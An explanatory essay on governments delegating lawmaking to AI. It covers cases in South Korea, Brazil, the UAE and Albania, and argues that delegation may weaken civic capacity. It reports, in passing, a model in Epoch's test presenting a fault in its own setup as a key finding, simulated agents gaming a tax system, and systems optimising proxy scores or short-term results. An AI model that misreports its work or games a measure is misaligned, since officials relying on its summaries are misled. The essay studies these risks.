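# Delegating Lawmaking and Policy to AI: Better Decisions Now, Weaker Self-Government Later

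## What it means to hand lawmaking to AI, and how far it has gone

Delegating lawmaking to AI means letting an AI system do part of the work of governing, such as predicting a law's effects, writing its text, or deciding what the rule should be. Legislators, ministers and officials in several countries already use such systems. Most rely on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which generate text in response to written requests. Supporters expect AI to help produce laws faster, with fewer mistakes and a better fit to the facts. Some scholars who see these benefits also worry about the long-term effect on the people who would otherwise do the work.

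The worry is that AI could improve a country's laws now and still leave it worse governed in fifty years. Suppose a parliament adopts an AI system to draft its tax bills, and for fifty years every budget is better than the one people would have written unaided. Members read the bills less closely each year, because close reading rarely turns up a fault. Committees stop replacing the tax lawyers who retire. Trade unions and business associations, which used to fight over every clause, let their own experts go. If the system then develops a fault, or voters come to want a different balance between the old and the young, hardly anyone remains who can spot the problem, write an alternative or make the government listen.

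The story could also end well. If the system keeps working and stays open to correction, the country will have had half a century of better tax law, while a neighbour that kept its lawmakers in practice will have had worse schools and longer hospital queues as a result. The likelier ending depends partly on how much the parliament hands over and on what terms.

### Four degrees of delegation

A senator asking a chatbot a question and an algorithm rewriting a statute's terms every month are both examples of delegation, but they have little else in common. A useful way to distinguish such cases is to ask what happens if nobody acts after the AI system produces its output.

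| Degree | What the AI system does | If no person acts | Furthest real case by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Answers questions, summarises, recommends | Nothing changes | An AI adviser to the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates |
| Drafting | Writes the text of a bill, rule or decision | The text has no force | A city ordinance in Brazil |
| Default decision | Makes a decision that stands unless a person overrides it | The decision takes effect | None in lawmaking; some health insurance decisions in the United States come close |
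| Binding decision | Makes a decision that officials cannot override | The decision takes effect, and would do so over an official's objection | None in lawmaking |

No state has let AI make binding law. The closest AI has come to making default decisions is in administering laws that people wrote. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Schneier and Sanders, a security technologist and a data scientist, describe how private insurers in the United States use algorithms to review, approve and deny coverage, including for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. If a refusal takes effect before any person has considered it, and stands unless the patient or a doctor contests it, the insurer has delegated a default decision about a public benefit.

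The clearest descriptions of the upper two degrees in lawmaking itself are hypothetical. In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, Cuéllar and Huq (2022) imagine a legislature enacting a pollution standard as a reinforcement-learning algorithm, a program that adjusts its behaviour according to the results it gets. The algorithm would set targets for factories and reset them as firms and their customers responded, so the standard would contain no fixed limit. In another of their examples, people set the goal of a vaccination campaign in advance and an algorithm keeps recalculating who gets the next dose. Either scheme would be a default decision if an official could suspend the algorithm's output, and a binding one if suspending it required a new law.

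Lawmakers can delegate more to AI in practice than they do formally, so it is hard to judge the degree of delegation from a country's rules of procedure. A council that votes on an AI system's draft has formally delegated only the drafting. But if its members lack the time, skill or incentive to reject the draft, their oversight is nominal and the draft works much like a default decision.

### Advice: presidents, senators and a Cabinet

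Advice is the hardest degree of delegation to see from outside, because it may leave no trace in the text of a law. In an unusually public example from South Korea, President Lee Jae Myung published a post on X on 21 October 2026 under the heading "I asked Gemini". Lee wanted the heads of two new bodies, one for investigating serious crimes and one for prosecutions, to attend Cabinet meetings, contrary to a convention of several decades. Son (2026), in *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs*, reported that Lee dismissed calls to exclude them as sophistry in the post and cited the Constitution and the Government Organization Act, under which the president directs the heads of all central agencies. The opposition objected that an agency that might have to investigate the president or his ministers should keep its distance from them.

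Lee's opponents then put their own questions to Gemini. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) collects the results. Kim Jae-won of the opposition People Power Party asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and Gemini's answer was that it could make their independence seem compromised. At a parliamentary audit, Yoon Sang-hyun, from the same party, cited an answer from Gemini that regular attendance was inappropriate. A third member, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question".

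These answers do not really contradict each other, because the one Lee published was about what the statute provides and the one Kim received was about how attendance would look. The politicians disagreed about which of these should settle the matter, and a chatbot that answers whatever it is asked leaves that choice to the user. Lee had not handed the decision to the AI either. He had been calling for the chiefs to attend since January, and his office insisted that "he only checked facts on laws with the AI". Although the dispute is rather weak evidence that any politician relies on an AI system to govern, it is good evidence that politicians will use one as an authority in an argument.

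Other politicians disclose less. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, contrasted Lee with US President Donald Trump, who said he uses AI but declined to explain how. Senator Tommy Tuberville has said he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare. Some governments have introduced official AI advisers. By 2024, according to Schneier and Sanders, the French government had produced its own model to help parliament consider amendments. In September 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) launched an AI adviser to its Cabinet, as Al Amir reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026).

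### Drafting: bills, regulations and the UAE's plan

The first known law written by an AI system is an ordinance in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre. In 2023 a councillor used ChatGPT to write it, on the small question of who pays when a water meter is stolen, and the council passed it. Sanders and Schneier (2025) stress in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that no legislature has to change its procedure for this to happen, because one member or assistant with a chatbot is enough. The other councillors did not know when they voted that AI had written the ordinance, and Sanders and Schneier doubt that knowing would have made a difference. Formally, the city delegated only the drafting, but the vote alone cannot show how carefully the members read the text.

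A handful of US lawmakers have volunteered that they did something similar. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution with text by ChatGPT and called it the first piece of federal legislation ever written by AI (Katie McQue, *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, in the newsletter Transformer). NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) describes three more cases. Representative Ro Khanna used ChatGPT for portions of federal legislation in 2023. That same year, New York Assembly member Clyde Vanel used an AI model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements. In 2024, Arizona state representative Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT for part of a bill on political deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people.

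These lawmakers chose to speak, so their number is a poor guide to how many others do the same in private. Staff figures are a better guide. According to Schneier and Sanders, by about the end of 2024, 20 per cent of US state legislative staff reported using AI and another 40 per cent were considering it. The 20 per cent covers every kind of use, much of which is probably closer to advice than to drafting.

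Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House of Representatives, described her daily use of AI to McQue in more detail. Priestley has no office and no paid staff. She uses language models to summarise long bills for colleagues whose votes she wants, to suggest changes to particular provisions, and to compare how other states protect the data they hold. One such comparison led her to a Californian law, then to a conversation with a digital rights group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and finally to a bill of her own. She checks the results with another person, and told McQue that she does not know how many colleagues "are just blindly asking ChatGPT for things". AI seems to have let Priestley, a part-time legislator, do more of the work of lawmaking, whereas the worry about lost practice would predict that she does less. The same could not be said of a colleague who skipped the conversation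 and the second reader, though the resulting bill might look like hers.

Some reports that US agencies draft regulations with AI are second-hand or disputed. McQue writes that the Trump administration reportedly plans to use Gemini to draft federal transport regulations. She also writes that the Department of Education is experimenting with AI-assisted drafting, and that the company Vulcan Technologies says the department uses its tools. In a comment beneath the article, someone signing as Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, denies that the company works with the department. The commenter also says that nobody contacted the company, although McQue reports that it did not respond to her. The denial does not rule out that the department uses another company's tool.

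Virginia is a firmer case. Then-Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered all state agencies to use Vulcan's technology in a drive to cut regulation by a third. The software scans existing rules and guidance for passages that officials could remove or simplify. Ohio has used an AI tool to revise its administrative law since 2020, according to Sanders and Schneier. Both states have used AI on rules that people had already made, but deciding what to cut is still a policy choice, even if it attracts less notice than writing a new rule.

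The UAE has announced the most ambitious drafting programme of any government discussed here. In April 2025 it said it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones. *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), a summary of the plan by the law firm Akin Gump, quotes Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's vice-president and ruler of Dubai, as saying that the system "will change how we create laws". The AI would draw on a database that links laws to court judgments and government services and tracks the effects of each law. The Dubai Media Office said the system was expected to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent, across research, drafting, evaluation and enactment, and announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the project.

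Nineteen months later the system was still in development. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), an Arabic newspaper report of 20 November, covers a speech on its status by Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary general of the UAE Cabinet. The government hopes to offer the system to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027. It would identify gaps in the law and propose drafts, which specialists would then review. The 70 per cent figure is still a target, so there are no results yet to show whether the system produces better laws or only produces them faster.

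Al Hammadi's other goals go beyond drafting. The government wants to move half of its work within two years to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. She gave the example of an agent that processes a trade licence application and issues the licence, while the applicant can find out who is responsible and object to a mistake. This would be a default decision. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports that a new federal decree-law requires human review of AI-generated decisions, and it is unclear how the agent would fit with that requirement.

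### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government promised to use AI for more than drafting. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new Cabinet that included "Diella", an animated figure he introduced as the world's first virtual minister. He said public tenders, in which companies bid for state contracts, would become "100% incorruptible". Firstpost reported that the ministries would hand over responsibility for awarding tenders to the AI step by step. If that had happened, Albania would have delegated at least default decisions over a large share of public spending.

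DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) notes that the decree appointing the Cabinet did not list Diella and made Rama himself responsible for its "establishment and functioning". The constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. When Rama had a video message from the avatar played in parliament on 18 September, opposition members banged on their desks and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in a chamber of 140, Fortune (2025) reported. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the avatar had drawn the opposition into debating a cartoon when it should have been debating the government. His complaint fits that session rather well, and the harm to self-government it describes arose before the system had decided anything.

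By November 2026 Diella was in practice an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online service portal, where it had started as a chatbot in January 2025. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports the government's figures, which the avatar recited in a video: more than 3 million interactions, and help in issuing more than 160,000 documents. Since about the start of November, citizens have been able to describe what they need in ordinary language, and the system finds the right service and helps to complete the form. This work is useful, but it involves no judgement about policy.

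On 17 November Rama introduced a new model of centralised public purchasing. According to the government's account of the event, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026), technology will support every link in the process while decision-making "will remain human". Rama said that work on the new electronic purchasing system was ready to begin, and that Diella was still being prepared for its part, which would include technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Fourteen months after the announcement, then, the government had yet to build the system that was to run the tenders, and its stated aim had changed from awarding contracts to supporting the people who award them. Diella's influence over the awards will depend largely on how often those people depart from the system's evaluation.

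The National Agency for Information Society developed Diella and oversees it. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), drawing on the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. The investigation continues, and Diella's development was not among the tenders in question. Even so, the case gives some support to Kayser-Bril's warning in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a system outsiders cannot audit would make collusion safer, because someone could tamper with the code or the training data without leaving a trace. On this view, Albania would have moved the opportunity for corruption from the ministries to the agency that maintains the software.

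### How an AI system differs from other delegates

Modern states already rely on delegation to make law. Legislators seldom write their own bills. Staff do much of the drafting, and interest groups supply proposals that lawmakers sometimes adopt wholesale, as legal experts told NPR. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that interns aged about twenty write a lot of legislation and that AI "might be an improvement on some of them". Sanders and Schneier conclude that the risks of AI-written law "are not dramatically different from what we endure today". That is reasonable if the concern is the quality of the next bill, but over decades the comparison depends on who or what lawmakers delegate to.

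Elected representatives are citizens' most familiar delegates. Voters choose them, can dismiss them, and hear them defend their decisions. Choosing and dismissing them gives voters practice in self-government. With an AI system, voters choose at most the people who choose the system, and no candidate answers for its reasoning.

Civil servants are further from the voters than legislators are, and legislators have long struggled to control them. Cuéllar and Huq list the usual problems: regulators may want different things from the legislature, grow too close to an industry, or slack off. They argue that writing an algorithm into a law could reduce these problems, because legislators would settle more of the enforcement in advance. Under such a law, human judgement would shift to the engineers who design the tool, who may know little about refugees or factories and whom the public cannot easily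 see. Unlike software, civil servants learn on the job and teach their successors, and they can object, resign or refuse an unlawful order. A state that needs their service has to take some account of them. This is one form of leverage, the power that people have over a state because it needs their work, taxes, compliance or service.

Like an AI drafting tool, lobbyists offer free or cheap text to legislators who are short of help. Sanders and Schneier cite research on US state bills finding that the legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from elsewhere. AI drafting should therefore be compared with legislatures that already borrow text, and an AI system under a legislator's own control might well replace a lobbyist and leave the legislator more independent. Schneier and Sanders say they may prefer that arrangement. But others can usually guess what a lobbyist's client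 wants, and rival lobbyists push the other way. AI companies also have interests, especially in how the law treats AI, and Priestley worries that one could slant its model's drafts without anyone noticing. If most offices used the same model, its slant or mistakes would affect all of them at once.

Independent central banks are the best precedent for those who favour delegation. Many countries let appointed experts set interest rates because politicians facing an election are tempted to cut rates too soon, and hardly anyone thinks this has ended self-government. But a central bank has a narrow mandate and publishes its reasons, and the legislature can change the statute. Universities, newspapers and commercial banks also employ plenty of economists who can tell when the bank has erred. An AI system that drafted or decided law in every field would not have a narrow mandate, and its outside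 critics might be relying on the same system. Central banks show that a society can safely hand over a decision while enough people elsewhere keep the relevant skill, but they offer less reassurance about what happens when people do not keep it.

### Whether people would accept it

Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that many people feel "somewhat of an ick factor" about laws written by a non-human author. He summed up the Korean reaction as "We elected a president, not an algorithm", and thought Americans might reason the same way. This is an informed guess about public opinion.

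Voters have had a few chances to decide on this in elections. Kayser-Bril recounts that Andrew Gray stood for the British Parliament as an "AI-powered" candidate, promising to use software called Polis, and won 99 votes out of about 36,000 (roughly 0.3 per cent). In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on a promise to put AI on the ballot, and won 327 out of about 11,500 (roughly 3 per cent). Unknown candidates without a party tend to do badly whatever they propose, so these results are weaker evidence of voters' views on AI than they seem. Albania's figures suggest more acceptance, since people evidently will use an AI system to get a document. But using an AI system for a form does not mean consenting to its decisions, and governments can expand such services without ever asking for that consent. Sanders and Schneier's account of Porto Alegre fits that pattern, because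 the public could hardly object to something that the council itself did not know.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that delegation could improve policy now and still leave a society worse off later can be set out as a chain:

1. AI systems soon improve policy quality, which means how well laws and decisions serve the people they govern, judged by results and not by who made them.
2. Success leads governments to delegate more, so that lawmakers, officials and citizens get less practice in governing.
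3. At least one of three things then declines: civic capacity, the skill of officials, or people's leverage over the state. Civic capacity is what citizens need to govern themselves, namely knowledge, judgement, the habit of taking part, the belief that it matters, and the ability to organise.
4. A society needs these things to notice and correct the failures of its AI systems, and to redirect policy when its values change.
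5. Such failures, including failures to follow a change in values, are likely enough and costly enough to outweigh the gain in the first premise.

If all five hold, a society that delegates for the sake of better policy ends up worse off than one that delegated less.

The first premise is a concession. If AI drafts turn out to be poor, the case against delegation is simpler and doesn't need the other four premises. Otherwise, all four must be true for the argument to work. A reader who gives each of them an 80% chance, assuming the earlier premises are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). The third premise is easier to satisfy than it looks because a decline in any one of the three is enough, provided it is the kind of decline that matters for the fourth premise.

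The cases so far bear mainly on the second premise, and the evidence is mixed. Before its legislative system had produced a result, the UAE set a target of moving half of its government's work to AI agents, which suggests that governments may delegate more before earlier delegation has succeeded. Albania's government scaled back its promise. Priestley took on more of a legislator's work with AI than she could have managed alone, while Calo warns of lawmakers who never learn to write a law. None of these arrangements is old enough to show the decline that the third premise describes.

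Those who think a well-made AI would govern better permanently can dispute the argument at several points. They can say that time saved on drafting would go into public debate, or that AI systems will come to detect and fix their own failures more reliably than experienced citizens do. They can also accept the first four premises and reject the fifth, arguing that bad policy kills people every year, and that a country which refuses AI's help accepts those certain deaths to guard against a failure that may never happen.

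## What counts as better policy, and whether AI delivers it

The first premise is that AI systems soon improve policy quality. Supporters and critics often have different improvements in mind, so comparing laws made with AI to laws made without it may not settle whether the premise is true. The evidence is also much stronger for some improvements than for others.

### Three senses of "better"

A law can be better drafted, with clear text that fits with other laws and has no unintended gaps. It can be more effective, doing more to reach its stated goal for the same cost. Or it can have better goals, closer to what the people it governs need or would want on reflection. A competent lawyer can judge the drafting in an afternoon. Judging effectiveness takes data and some idea of what would have happened without the law. Measurement can't settle whether a goal is right, because people who agree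 on all the facts may still want different things.

An imaginary housing law shows how these can differ. The old act pays builders a subsidy to provide "suitable homes for families on the waiting list". It doesn't define "home", so some builders claim the subsidy for holiday flats. Builders complete 20,000 homes a year under the act, and 12,000 of them have two or more bedrooms.

The government then asks an AI system to rewrite the act. The new text defines its terms and excludes holiday flats, so it is better drafted. It also replaces the vague old aim with one officials can count, the number of homes completed each year. The system finds a subsidy that produces 30,000 homes a year for the same money, so the new act is also much more effective at its stated goal. But a fixed payment per home is most profitable on the smallest flats. Only 6,000 of the new homes have two or more bedrooms,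 and families on the waiting list now wait longer.

Those families would say the new act has a worse goal, though a single 25-year-old who has just found a studio flat might disagree. The old wording was sloppy, but it kept attention on the families and left open who should come first. The new act settled that question in a definition, and a member of parliament who saw only the clean text and the rising total could easily have missed it.

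### How a measure drifts from the goal

Governments choose a measure because it usually rises and falls with something they care about. At first, completing more homes meant housing more families, because officials had easy ways to raise the total that also helped families, such as issuing permits faster. Once those ran out, the cheapest way to raise the total was to build smaller homes. A measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target, which economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

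Part of the drift is statistical and would happen even if no builder reacted to the rules. Suppose every possible policy has a true value *G* and a measured score *M* = *G* + *E*, where *E* is the measurement error. Picking the policy with the highest score selects partly for a high *G* and partly for a high *E*. If *G* and *E* are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, a policy with score *M* has an expected true value of *M*/2. A policy that scores 2 is then worth 1 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. Searching harder still finds better policies in this case, but the average gap between score and true value grows from 1 to 3.

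The result is worse if extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. The highest scores then come mostly from error, and a long search can end with a policy barely better than average. An AI system can compare far more policies than a committee can, so it is more likely to find ones that score well because of error.

Some things people value have no good measure. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) warn that government by data gives too much weight to measurable quantities and may neglect trust, solidarity and freedom. They add that there is no established science for choosing which goal to optimise.

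Short evaluations make the problem worse. A government testing an AI system will probably want results within a year or two. In the housing example, it would know by then how many homes had been completed. It would take perhaps ten years to learn whether the studios had emptied, or whether children in overcrowded flats had fallen behind at school. A system that sacrificed long-term outcomes for quick ones would do well in the trial, even if nobody had designed it to make that trade-off. If the government used the results to decide which system to keep, it would again favor systems that make this trade-off. Harms that take years to appear would not count against the system at this stage, though they matter a great deal for the argument's last premise.

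The quickest way to assess an AI system's legal drafting is to have another AI system score it. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with a patent attorney's on five qualities of the same patent drafts. The scores had a correlation of 0.717 overall, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The correlation was only 0.103 for the strength of the claims, the part of a patent that defines what it protects. A drafting system trained on this judge's scores could raise them without writing stronger claims.

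*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found a similar problem with the entrance exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputes over public contracts. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, marked answers written by several models. It consistently gave higher marks than the human examiners and missed many of the legal weaknesses they had listed. Newer models may well mark more strictly, but the patent study, from September 2026, shows that the general problem remains.

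### Policies that learning systems found in games and simulations

The experiments in which AI came closest to designing policy are several years old and used learning systems with much narrower abilities than today's language models. They mostly tested effectiveness at achieving a goal the researchers had chosen.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates an economy of four or ten workers who gather materials, trade and build houses. The workers are rewarded for income and penalized for effort, and the more skilled ones earn more for the same work. A simulated planner sets income tax rates at the start of each tax year and shares out the revenue equally. The workers and the planner learn by trial and error, adapting to each other as taxes and behavior change. Simulating this adaptation is an advantage over predicting from past data, which may not show how people would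 behave under a tax they have never faced.

In a very simple version of the economy, the planner set almost the same taxes as the Saez formula, a standard result in tax theory. In the fuller version with four workers, its taxes scored 8 per cent higher than the formula's on a measure of average welfare that favours low earners, and 12 per cent higher on equality multiplied by productivity. It did so even though the workers had learned to game the tax system.

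The ranking of the taxes still depended on the goal. An earlier paper on the system, *The AI Economist* (2020), found that the planner's taxes gave 47 per cent more equality and 11 per cent less productivity than no taxes. If the goal is equality times productivity, this is a gain of about 31 per cent (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). But someone who cared more about productivity might multiply equality by the fourth power of productivity. By that standard, the same taxes are about 8 per cent worse than none (1.47 × 0.89⁴ ≈ 0.92), and more computing power wouldn't help to decide between the two standards.

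*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about the choice of welfare measure. It adds that the ranking also depends on the simulation including every way people can respond. Real taxpayers can emigrate, hire an accountant or vote against the government. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their results to any actual economy.

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), a study at the AI company DeepMind, made the votes of human players the goal. Four players received coins in each round. One always received ten, and the other three each received the same number, between two and ten. Each player chose how many to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule then divided it among the players.

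To find a popular rule, the researchers trained simulated players to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used a learning system to search for the rule that won the most votes from these players. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

| Rival to the AI's rule | How the rival divided the fund | Vote for the AI's rule |
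|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally, whatever each player had put in | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each player had put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins that players had put in | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | Mainly to the poorer players, when players started unequal | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | By the referee's own judgement | 63.3% |

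The first three comparisons involved 2,508 people. The AI's rule rewarded players for the share of their own coins they contributed, which helped those who had started with little. Unlike the liberal egalitarian rule, it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. When the starting positions were most unequal, its share of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule fell to 47.4 per cent, which was statistically a tie.

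The rule trained on selfish players failed with real people. It paid mainly the three poorer players, a majority who might have been expected to vote for it, but the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. The system had optimised for a wrong picture of human behaviour, and the researchers found the mistake by testing the rule on people.

The win over human referees is impressive, but the referees were 61 former players with about an hour's training, who earned £2 for every vote. An experienced official or mediator might have done better. A session lasted only 20 to 30 minutes, so the votes could not reflect any slow effects of a rule. People had also chosen popularity as the goal, and the system found a popular way to divide the money. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and say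 their results do not support "AI government".

### What current models can do

Current models compare best with people in forecasting, which matters because lawmakers have to predict what a law will do. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between professional forecasters and AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two sides were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual program.

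A second test supports the same conclusion. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI forecasters were statistically level with skilled people on its own benchmark. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

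This is strong evidence about one part of policy work. Contest questions have to resolve soon enough to be scored, and they are usually about what will happen. A legislator choosing between four housing bills needs to know what would happen under each. At most one will become law, so nobody can directly score the forecasts for the other three.

The evidence on drafting is less direct. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) judges that drafting is perhaps the policymaking task that language models currently do best, but tests against professionals have mostly used documents other than statutes. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), evaluators preferred consumer complaints written by human experts to those written by Anthropic's model Claude. Claude met the formal requirements, but its arguments and requests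 for relief were sometimes formulaic. This result may well understate how well AI would draft laws, because Anthropic has since released much stronger models and a statute needs consistency more than a moving story. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) discusses statutes and calls the models' ability limited, but its example is a gun law that ChatGPT wrote in February 2024.

Research on how well AI does policy analysis has only just begun. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) created the first benchmark for turning the findings of reports, such as those on social care, into recommendations to agencies. They conclude that leading models have the potential to bring out the key issues and lessons. *Sci2Pol* (2025) tests whether models can turn scientific papers into policy briefs, and groups their failures into missing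 context, invented facts, unsuitable tone and advice that is hard to act on.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of current models with working officials on policy analysis, and commercial testers have little reason to produce one. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) describes a new benchmark of valuable professional work that excludes government because its makers wanted to focus on the fields where they expect the best models to matter most.

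The nearest substitute is a test by the research group Epoch AI on its own work, which resembles a policy unit's in some respects, since it involves planning research, analysing data and writing up findings for outsiders. Epoch gave six models 11 such tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models met 65 per cent of those standards on average. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from an employee.

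One of the failures would be dangerous in a ministry. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. An official who read only the summary could have based a decision on a result caused by a fault in the set-up.

Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

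In the first round, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In Kapoor and colleagues' first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. Those papers were about AI, not policy, and Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. Epoch dropped one charting task from its test after a model learned to do it acceptably, which also suggests that the limits of AI's abilities are shifting.

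Only some of the work of lawmaking can be checked against a correct answer. Checking a bill for contradictions with existing statutes is rather like checking code, and an estimate of what a subsidy will cost next year can later be compared with the actual cost. But there is no correct answer to check against when deciding whether families or single people should come first, and better models will not change that.

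The evidence therefore covers short-term prediction, writing documents that resemble legislation, and dividing money in artificial settings with a fixed goal. It does not cover whole statutes in force, foreign policy, criminal justice or constitutional reform, and it includes no direct test of whether AI chooses better goals than people do.

### The low standard set by human lawmaking

The premise can hold despite these gaps, because AI only has to improve on the laws that people make now. Human lawmaking is often slow, and interest groups write some of the bills that legislators adopt. Cary Coglianese told NPR that people have "their own frailties, biases, limitations", and that AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking. Human legislators are also judged over a short period, at the next election. People who are not yet born cannot vote, so a government has an incentive to leave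 them with debts, unfunded pensions and a warmer climate. A system that applied the same goal to the next fifty years, and did not need to win an election, could serve them much better.

Cuéllar and Huq suggest that AI could even improve how legislatures choose goals. A learning algorithm needs a cost function, a formula for how bad each kind of error is. To write one for the housing act, members would have had to say how many studio flats are worth one family home. The debate would have been uncomfortable, but voters could have followed it, and the loss of family homes would not have come as a surprise. Cuéllar and Huq also see a benefit in rules that keep adjusting to new facts, since a legislature can act only occasionally.

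They recognise that both advantages have drawbacks. Legislators would have to trust the people who build the algorithm and supply its training data, so an industry that now lobbies legislators could try to influence the engineers instead. A law that updates itself could also let an old majority go on governing long after voters have replaced it. And making a goal more explicit doesn't necessarily make it more complete. If legislators forgot to put a value on short commutes, for example, a system that optimised hard would probably sacrifice them.

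An AI system will likewise protect future people only if its goal includes them. Koster and colleagues' system learned to win the votes of current players, a goal that would not have rewarded saving anything for players yet to join. A parliament that neglects the future can give its AI system a goal that does the same. It could instead ask the system for the best tax under each of several goals, and how much worse off each tax would leave people in fifty years, then choose for itself. Used as an adviser, AI could help the parliament choose better goals.

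Most recent studies compare AI working alone with people working alone, whereas a legislature that delegates only advice or drafting combines the two. A draft that meets 65 per cent of a professional standard is not good enough to replace staff, but it could greatly help a legislator who has none, such as Monique Priestley in Vermont. Hong and colleagues note that someone still has to find and fix each mistake in such work. For now, much of the gain from AI drafting depends on lawmakers and their staff having the skill to do this, which they will gradually lose according to the argument against delegation.

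## The capacity for self-government and the argument that it fades without use

Citizens, as well as lawmakers and their staff, may have to catch an AI system's mistakes. They live with the results of a law, so they often notice problems first, and then they have to make the government listen. They need civic capacity to do this, and it is one of the three things that might decline according to the argument's third premise. The fear that this capacity fades under a government that manages people's affairs too well is much older than AI. The writers who first expressed it reasoned mainly from human motives and a few historical examples, so they are better at showing how a decline could happen than how likely it is.

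### Five things that can fade separately

Suppose a town lets an AI system plan its bus routes, which residents and councillors used to argue over every spring, and the bus service improves. Any one of the five parts of civic capacity could then fade while the other four remained.

| Part of civic capacity | How it could fade by itself |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Residents no longer know who sets the routes, what they cost or what the alternatives were |
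| Judgement | They can recite the cost of every route, but cannot tell a good reason for closing one from a bad reason |
| Habit of taking part | They could still judge the plan, but nobody thinks of going to the spring meeting any more |
| Belief that it matters | They go to the meeting, but expect the plan to pass unchanged and keep their objections to themselves |
| Ability to organise | Three hundred passengers want the same route back and would all turn up to say so, but their association has folded and none of them knows who the others are |

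AI could easily strengthen some of these and weaken others. A resident with a chatbot can probably recover the missing knowledge in an evening, but a passengers' association takes years to rebuild. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), an article in the Journal of Democracy, similarly predicts that AI will make votes that citizens can trigger, for example by petition, cheaper and more frequent by drafting the law and helping campaigns to mobilise, but that it may also weaken deliberation and civil society. More petitions would therefore be weak evidence that people were still good at governing themselves.

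### Losing a skill and never learning it

Atrophy, the loss of civic capacity through lack of practice, can happen to a society in two ways. Someone who argued about bus routes for thirty years and then stopped would lose some of that skill. Someone who came of age after such decisions were delegated to AI would never have developed it, so a society's capacity can decline even if nobody forgets anything.

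The second way is also slow. Suppose people take part in public life from the age of 20 to 70, there are equal numbers of every age, and nobody loses a skill. Ten years after the practice stops, a fifth of these adults have never had any. That share rises to half after 25 years and to all of them after 50. For the first decade or two, experienced people still hold most of the senior posts, so a trial lasting a few years would find almost no harm. By the time the harm is obvious, most of those who could have taught the young have retired.

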